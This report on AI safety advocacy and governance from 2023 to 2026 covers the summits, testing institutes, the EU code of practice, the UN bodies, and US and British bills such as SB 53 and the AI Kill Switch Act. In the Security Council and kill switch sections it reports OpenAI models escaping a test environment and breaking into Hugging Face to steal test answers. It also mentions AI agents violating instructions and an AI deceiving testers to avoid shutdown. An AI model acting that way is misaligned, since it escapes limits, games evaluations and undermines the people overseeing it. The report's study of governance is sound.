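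None of these agreements bound anyone. The summits also moved away from safety, as their names show. Each host government chose the theme, so the place that safety campaigners won on the agenda in 2023 lasted only until the next host took over. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", while Britain declined to sign partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security. By 2026 the American policy analyst Dean Ball found that talk of very powerful AI was considered slightly impolite in global policy circles, where many people saw "artificial general intelligence" as an American imperialist idea.

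That last account comes from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026), the fullest recent argument for putting access first. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, and he warns readers to discount his view for that reason.

The Seoul promises came closest to a substantive rule, since companies agreed in advance to stop in certain circumstances. But each company set its own limits, and no outside body could enforce them. Segerie cites ratings by the non-profit SaferAI in which the best company, Anthropic, scored 35% for managing risk. A hypothetical company that combined the best practices of all the rated companies would have scored only 59%.

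The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a continuing series of reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. According to the announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), the report would inform discussions in New Delhi, but the governments there talked mainly about other things. Some campaigners think the series is too timid. When an interim update appeared in October 2025, Connor Leahy, a prominent advocate of stopping the race to superintelligence, complained that it left out loss of control and extinction altogether.

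### The testing institutes

The summits' most tangible result is the government offices that examine AI models. At the Bletchley summit, Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute and the United States announced its own. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and others followed, and at the Seoul summit they agreed to form a network. Before this, no government had staff who could test whether a leading model could, for example, help someone plan a biological attack.

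How much of this the campaign caused varies by country. Britain had already funded the taskforce, and the American institute grew out of the same preparations as Biden's order. The summit gave both governments a deadline for having something to announce. It seems fair to credit the campaign with the institutes' focus on catastrophic risks and with some of their staff. Segerie says that about 150 of the 400 or so alumni of a training programme he founded now work in the field, some of them at the British institute and the EU's AI Office. He calls the existence of competent agencies "a small miracle" and attributes it largely to a decade of such training. The campaign's allies now hold posts in the state, a kind of access that Amenta and colleagues thought more telling than recognition.

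Both founding institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and said it would focus on serious crime and national security rather than bias. It still has an international role, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as the secretariat. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its new instructions stressed voluntary agreements with companies and the assessment of foreign models.

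Renaming the institutes showed how easily a minister could redirect their testing, though the testing continued. The British government gave its institute no legal right to inspect anything, so its work depends on companies choosing to give it access to their models. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI judged that the institutions needed for independent assessments "remain embryonic". It added that most countries, including many rich ones, could not assess the most capable models at all.

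### The European code of practice

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act became law in 2024. It requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it describes these duties in a few lines and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must convince the Commission by other means. The consultation on the code was therefore about what a binding law, already passed, would require in practice.

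About 430 organisations and individuals answered the opening call for views in the summer of 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the drafting process that September. They included model makers, smaller companies that build on the models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against risk.

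| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | A broad list of systemic risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft | December 2024 | More detail, after some 350 written responses |
| Third draft | March 2025 | A shorter text with four risks that every company must assess, while discrimination and several others became optional |
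| Final code | July 2025, two months late | The same four risks (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation) in one of three chapters |

Almost everyone involved complained about the code or how it was drafted. Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act called it undemocratic that the third draft made protections for fundamental rights optional. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out because the code did too little about false information. Copyright holders thought the copyright chapter was weaker than the law it was meant to apply. Meta called an early version unworkable and refused to sign the final one, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, objected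 that model makers got their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly submitted and voted on questions in an app.

The same organisation had counted 97 meetings on AI in 2023 between senior Commission officials and outsiders. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

Safety campaigners nevertheless did better than most. A company that signs must now assess whether people could lose control of its model, a subject that governments had by then almost dropped from their summits. It must also let outside evaluators test the model, with some exceptions. Seats alone may not explain these gains, because groups concerned with discrimination also had seats and lost ground. The Commission chose as chairs several scientists who were already worried about loss of control, so the campaign may have succeeded when those appointments were made.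 The hundreds of comments then went to people who already partly agreed with them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Segerie doubts that it will use this power much without more political pressure, since it has barely enforced the EU's law on social media.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), an Independent International Scientific Panel of 40 experts publishes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other stakeholders together for up to two days a year. Neither may deal with military AI. The UN must fund both from existing resources and voluntary donations.

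The Dialogue ends each year with a summary by its two chairs, so no government has to agree to anything. The only step towards a mandate comes in 2027, when the chairs must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas". In the session that opens that September, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

Governments accepted this design by consensus. A month later, however, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the United States voted against the appointments. An American diplomat told the Assembly that the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that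 authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its first report in about three months. It found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that evidence is accumulating of AI agents violating their instructions. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof of a danger may get it too late to act. It also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they rarely include measurement of their effects. It judged that the summits and other venues where governments meet companies were each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and that a UN platform working alongside them was one promising option for a continuous dialogue open to every country.

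These findings carry some weight because the panel's members included experts from the United States, China and Russia. The members endorsed the report as a broad consensus, not line by line. But the panel's terms bar it from recommending a licence, a limit or any other measure that a campaign could ask a legislature to adopt.

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compares the statements that governments submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The shared theme was access to the technology, and few statements proposed any forum for keeping AI development from endangering peace or security. UN Secretary-General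 Guterres also spoke mainly of access and of protecting children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

### One "takeover" in 1,534 submissions

Segerie's team searched the 1,534 written submissions that organisations sent to the Dialogue. "Cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Segerie concluded that almost nobody had raised existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, even among groups interested enough to write in.

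The search matched exact strings, which is a poor way to measure a concern that people can express without the word "takeover". A reader of the article had a language model review every submission, and it found that 108 of them (7%) raised loss of control or something close to it. The African Union, for example, warned that an AI could deceive its testers to avoid being shut down.

Segerie accepted the correction but kept his main claim. He used another model to re-read 64 submissions that his own tool had tagged as being about AI pursuing its own goals. About nine, or 0.6% of the 1,534 submissions, wrote of extinction, human disempowerment or an uncontrollable superintelligence. Nine is best read as a minimum, since he started from 64 submissions and the other reader found 108. Neither of them reported checking a sample by hand. "Under 1%" may well be right for explicit talk of extinction,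 and the single result for "takeover" mostly reflects word choice. More than 200 submissions called for "red lines", agreed limits on what AI may do, which suggests more support for rules than the search results imply.

The count is also weak evidence about policymakers, because most of the submissions came from outside government. Some of the omissions were deliberate. Segerie describes a joint text that about ten organisations sent to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for AI red lines, but their text named no risks because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign the joint text and sent its own version.

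Co-optation theory predicts that groups will soften their demands once they have a seat, but these groups softened theirs beforehand to get one. Segerie admits that CeSIA did something similar when it removed the risks page from its website, which he now regrets.

### The Security Council, September 2026

France used its September 2026 presidency of the UN Security Council to convene a session on AI on the 23rd. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explains in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that a series of accidents prompted the session. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to their test. Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*,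 reports that the Hugging Face break-in involved about 17,600 separate actions over five days, and that the session was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Four people briefed the Council. The requests below come from Stanciuc and from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | Requests |
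|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel | Licences for the most advanced AI, a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, ways to verify promises, notification of serious incidents |
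| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory publication of full records of what AI agents did, more open-source AI |

Bengio could ask for licences here because he spoke for himself rather than for a panel that is barred from prescribing policy. All four wanted better incident reporting. Altman also said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

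The governments' answers had changed less than the subject. Kratsios said, much as he had a year before, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that he saw no reason to pause, and that Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls. France called for common rules under the UN, and China for cooperation that gave development and security equal weight. The United States and Russia can both veto Security Council resolutions.

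The session was a briefing, so it did not have to end in a decision. Barrot calls it the first step in an international regulatory effort that will take time but is irreversible. That it is irreversible is hard to believe after the summits, because Biden's order and the Bletchley agenda also looked settled for about a year.

The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in the Assembly's general debate in 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier. It also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, the one topic on which all four briefers had agreed. The two governments disagreed about everything else in the chamber and found it easier to settle this issue between themselves.

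### Have policymakers had the conversation?

Segerie estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. He thinks at least a third of those he has met at international forums do not know that serious people worry about it. If he is right, campaigners who demand a licensing law are addressing people who don't understand its purpose, and even a good law will go unenforced.

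His evidence comes mostly from his own meetings, which nobody else can check, though few people have attended as many. His best example is from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. He also reports that 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles about every five and a half months. That growth rate must be recent, because five members in early 2023 doubling that often would have exceeded the size of Congress by spring 2026. He counts only about three members who push for safety despite some disadvantage to themselves.

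The opposing view is that summits and panels let governments appear to act while requiring little of them and leaving companies free to continue. Transformer reports a related fear among activists of "safetywashing", in which companies use safety advocates' work as cover for building more powerful models. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, found it ironic that a Security Council designed for 1945 was trying to govern systems that change faster than diplomats can agree.

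The two views lead to different predictions about governments that have heard the argument many times, as the American government has. Its officials listened to Bengio, Altman and Amodei in 2023, created an AI safety institute and issued an executive order. Their successors renamed the institute, revoked the order and have told the UN Security Council two years running that they reject global governance of AI. A lack of conversation is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle in Washington. Ball similarly objected to Segerie that policymakers have heard about very powerful AI and chosen to dismiss it. Segerie replied that they distrust the messengers, which calls for advocates independent of American companies.

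Segerie's own experience is also awkward for his theory. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, ministers' advisers accepted that AI was a danger to cybersecurity but went no further. He thinks one conversation changes almost nobody's mind and people need to hear a message repeatedly from independent sources. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any failed conversation can be taken as a reason to have another.

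His account is more convincing for many smaller countries. The panel found that most states lack the expertise to take part meaningfully, and delegates can't have dismissed loss of control if they have never heard of it. But those states have few leading AI companies to regulate. Their main power comes from their numbers, as it did in the vote for the nuclear ban.

"Appearing to act" describes the summit declarations and the first Dialogue quite well, but it is a poor description of the institutes and the European code. Britain spent substantial sums and hired people who could find faults in a company's product, and the EU attached its consultation to a law. Even Segerie, who wants access first, thinks the main way his approach could fail is by raising awareness without asking for anything specific. He urges campaigners to agree on one shared demand before they return to the Dialogue, which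 next meets in New York in May 2027.

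## AI safety campaigns for specific rules

Campaigners who follow Segerie's advice to look for one shared demand have many options. Since March 2023, AI safety groups and sympathetic legislators have asked for a pause in training, a legal duty of care, published safety plans, a government power to shut systems down, and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. By December 2026, California and New York had enacted disclosure rules, but Congress had enacted none of the proposals.

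### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute called on companies to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

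After the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, no company paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The Senate hearings and the Bletchley summit came within eight months of the letter, so its substantive demand may have helped put AI on the political agenda. But politicians were already paying attention to AI because of ChatGPT, and the extinction statement, which called for no specific policy, came between the letter and the summit.

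No single body could have granted the request for a pause, because it required several competing companies to stop together, and each had reason to expect the others to continue.

### California's SB 1047

A state legislature can act alone, and most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included Encode, a youth-led group, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

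The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed by both chambers, covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It required developers to take reasonable care that a model would not cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

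Wiener said the bill would only write into law what large companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it.

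The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. An override needs two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 of the 80 Assembly members, six more than had voted for the bill. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

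### The working group and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom named three experts to advise the state on safeguards: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. The report did not endorse any bill, but it recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders evaluate models.

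Wiener had already introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Its early versions revived the least disputed parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, after the report came out, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 votes in favour in the Assembly. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

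Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: to publish a safety framework, to publish a report before releasing each new model, to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and to report critical safety incidents. The table compares these duties with the vetoed bill.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
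| Safety plan | Write it before training, follow it, publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it, publish it |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer has published its report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the largest developers must say how far outside evaluators took part |
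| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Risks from models used only inside the company | No separate report | Regular summaries to the state's emergency office |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, with an anonymous channel in the largest companies |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Operators of large computing clusters | Must check customers who could train a covered model | None |
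| Public computing cluster | State to plan one | State to plan one |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million (Pillsbury, 2024), compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53 (BillTrack50). SB 1047's large fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or threatened public safety.

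SB 53 kept most of the disclosures to the state and the public that SB 1047 would have required, but almost none of its limits on what companies could build or release. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, which is fair but incomplete, because SB 53 also added separate reporting on models that a company uses only internally.

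The working group may have helped SB 53 become law. It gave Newsom a reason to change his mind that came from his own appointees, one of them a critic of the first bill, SB 1047, and most of the duties in SB 53 closely follow its recommendations. But by 2025 the leading companies had already published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, so a law requiring them added little to what those companies were doing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and a bill without a duty of care might have passed without the group's report. Independent audits would have been a greater burden on companies. Wiener's July version required them from 2030, in line with the group's support for outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement in September.

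Newsom created the group, which the campaign had never asked for, because a specific bill had reached his desk and he needed something to offer in its place. The group worked faster than most consultations because it had nine months to produce a written report and a legislator was waiting to turn the report into law. It probably made the disclosure rules easier to sign and did nothing for the other rules.

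Independent oversight has since returned to the state's agenda. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a California law that calls for such oversight.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed much the same sequence, but without a veto. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed the Senate by 58 to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22 in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

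Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, only after the sponsors agreed to replace most of it with text close to SB 53. The changes lowered the fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on unsafe releases. The final version kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a small oversight office inside New York's financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

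Two legislatures voted by large margins for a limit on releasing dangerous models, but two Democratic governors removed it, so the votes alone would have overstated the campaign's success. Both governors accepted disclosure rules within 15 months of the first veto, which suggests these were roughly the most a governor would sign at the time.

### The fight over state laws

American companies that dislike these laws can ask Congress to override them, which is called pre-emption. AI safety groups opposed this, and so, unusually for them, were campaigning to block something. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

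That was the most lopsided victory on AI policy to date, but safety groups were a small part of the winning side. Child-safety organisations, state attorneys general and governors of both parties also objected. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht credits the victory to opposition on the populist right, which the former White House adviser Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn channelled. He says the protest group PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside it.

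*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports another Republican attempt that autumn, which also failed. President Trump then signed an order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states with the loss of some federal broadband money. The president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 stayed in force. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Legisletter's *GUARDRAILS Act* records a bill by Senator Brian Schatz to cancel the order. The bill has five co-sponsors, all Democrats, and has not left committee.

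In 2026 the argument moved to what Congress should offer in exchange for overriding state rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden those rules for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments. As introduced, the bill also bars states from adding substantive duties on these subjects.

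The proposal would make the audits that California dropped mandatory nationwide, and in return no state could require more. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a different version that would make federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who accepts pre-emption in principle, says he would reject a federal standard that stopped states from going further.

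The state laws, though weak, are why industry wants a federal bill at all. Lieu told companies in November that their choice was between the federal government and fifty states. Each new state law makes the second option less attractive, so even a modest disclosure rule has some bargaining value.

### From a statement to a bill banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement with a different demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for developing it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff.

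Eleven months later the demand became a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on the 23rd. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out the main provisions:

1. Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence, ever.
2. Developers of advanced AI must pause until a new cabinet-level department has written safety rules and a process for reviewing models.
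3. The department monitors the most capable systems, supervises the removal of dangerous abilities and, if necessary, the destruction of a superintelligence.
4. Individuals who break the ban face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution.
5. The United States seeks international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

The definition would be hard to apply. The summary covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might already describe the best models on the market. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, including deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar says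 the pause would not cover all AI, but a company could reasonably fear the permanent ban would reach further than the sponsors intend.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in their own names. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but declined to support the ban, saying a "more measured approach" was necessary. The bill's precise text split potential allies, as theory predicts.

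Casar said some people, including in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The nuclear freeze campaign faced the same dispute, and Randall Forsberg addressed it in 1980 by asking both superpowers to stop. Sanders and Casar would have the United States pause first and negotiate in the meantime. Sanders argued that President Trump could reach a deal with Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan had with Mikhail Gorbachev.

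Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described it as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for more aggressive policy, even if the bill failed. That would be a modest gain for a movement, but a numbered bill (H.R. 10538 in the House, S. 5493 in the Senate) gives campaigners something to ask every candidate about, which the first pause letter did not.

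### The kill switch and the incident that prompted it

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

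The bill as introduced might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The sponsors may have left a gap by moving quickly, because the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened inside laboratories, where SB 53 at least requires reports.

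Supporters of Representatives Lieu and Moran's bill to require kill switches for AI models ranged from industry-friendly groups to ControlAI, which wants superintelligence prohibited. ControlAI's American director, Connor Leahy, called the bill "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed on extinction risk, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) notes that Moran had already introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in June.

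In the Senate, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill in mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on it, on Sanders's ban or on a safety bill by Senator Josh Hawley. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections was almost gone. Kennedy still tried to pass his bill quickly, but Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it, according to Mark (2026), in *AI kill switch bill is dead*. Paul could do this alone because the Senate can skip its usual stages only if no member objects.

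| Bill | Sponsors | Main provision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium, S. 4214 | Sanders | No new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee in March |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Lieu and Moran | Shutdown capability and federal power to order its use | House Homeland Security Committee |
| Senate kill switch bill | Kennedy | Companies must build a kill switch | Blocked from quick passage in September |
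| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte and Trahan | Audits, reporting and limits on state laws | Introduced in July, with a revision under discussion |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 | Casar and Sanders | Permanent ban, temporary pause and a new department | Introduced in September |

Lieu wants the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ends in January. His position is about to improve, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and their party won both chambers in the midterms. But Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Londono (2026) concludes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute,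 that only light regulation can survive. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so any AI law the president dislikes needs many Republican votes. The kill switch already has some Republican support, but none of the ban's lead sponsors are Republicans.

### The British bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The government repeated the intention more vaguely in July 2024, then kept postponing a bill. By June 2025 officials seemed to be planning a broad AI bill for 2026, according to BlueDot, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety. No such law is in force in December 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a private member's bill to create an AI authority, but few private members' bills pass without the government's help.

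British campaigners have had more success gathering signatures. By December 2025, ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The promise of a bill has helped campaigners little, because there is no text to amend or defend, and a minister can agree with all of those parliamentarians without acting.

BlueDot interviewed about 30 people who work in think tanks and campaign groups, and they disagreed about whether the bill was worth fighting for. Some thought it would not influence American companies, would use up political capital on weak rules, and might cause the AI Security Institute to lose its voluntary access to models. Others thought a government worried about catastrophic risk was too good an opportunity to miss.

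### Demands on companies

Campaigners have also gone to companies directly, which avoids legislatures and their vetoes. They usually demand that a company promise to stop under certain conditions, such as a model becoming too dangerous for its safeguards or competitors agreeing to stop too.

Anthropic made the best-known promise of the first kind in 2023, when it said it would pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November 2026 when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). Such a statement can embarrass a company about to go public, but nobody can sue over a voluntary commitment that the company has withdrawn.

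PauseAI tried to hold Google DeepMind to the promises the company made in Seoul. It protested outside the company's London office in June 2025, then got 60 British parliamentarians to sign a letter accusing the company of releasing a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, weeks before publishing full safety information. The demand was modest and easy to check, and it won national press coverage. But because no law backed the demand, the company could still decide what counted as a release.

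In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside the same office to make the second kind of demand. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say that the company would stop developing more powerful models if the others did. At Davos the following January, Hassabis told an interviewer that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined. The statement commits him to little, because a pause that starts only when everyone agrees gives each company a veto, just as a consensus rule does. Someone would also still have to check that the others had stopped.

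OpenAI's leaders have now proposed something similar. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) he also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He thought using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, a kind of training that improves a model's skills without necessarily improving its text prediction.

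The 2023 pause letter asked for a limit set at the level of one company's latest model, while the 2026 proposal at least asks for limits that can change. But companies made the proposal, and it depends on them. No laboratory has yet agreed to a numerical limit, and any limit they all accept might well be one that none of them expects to reach soon.

### What polls measure

In polls, large majorities support almost all of these demands. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 69% of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In the Future of Life Institute's own survey of 2,000 Americans in autumn 2025, 64% opposed superintelligence, either altogether or until it was proven safe. Lieu's office cites a figure from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, that 86% favour a guaranteed shutdown capability. The Alliance for Secure AI says that 81% of voters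 wanted candidates who support AI safety.

Most of these figures come from organisations that want the policy. Polls on SB 1047 show how much wording can matter. A supporter of the bill commissioned a YouGov survey in which 78% of voters nationally backed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support and 46% opposition among Californians. Few respondents in either poll can have read the bill, so they were mostly reacting to how the question described it.

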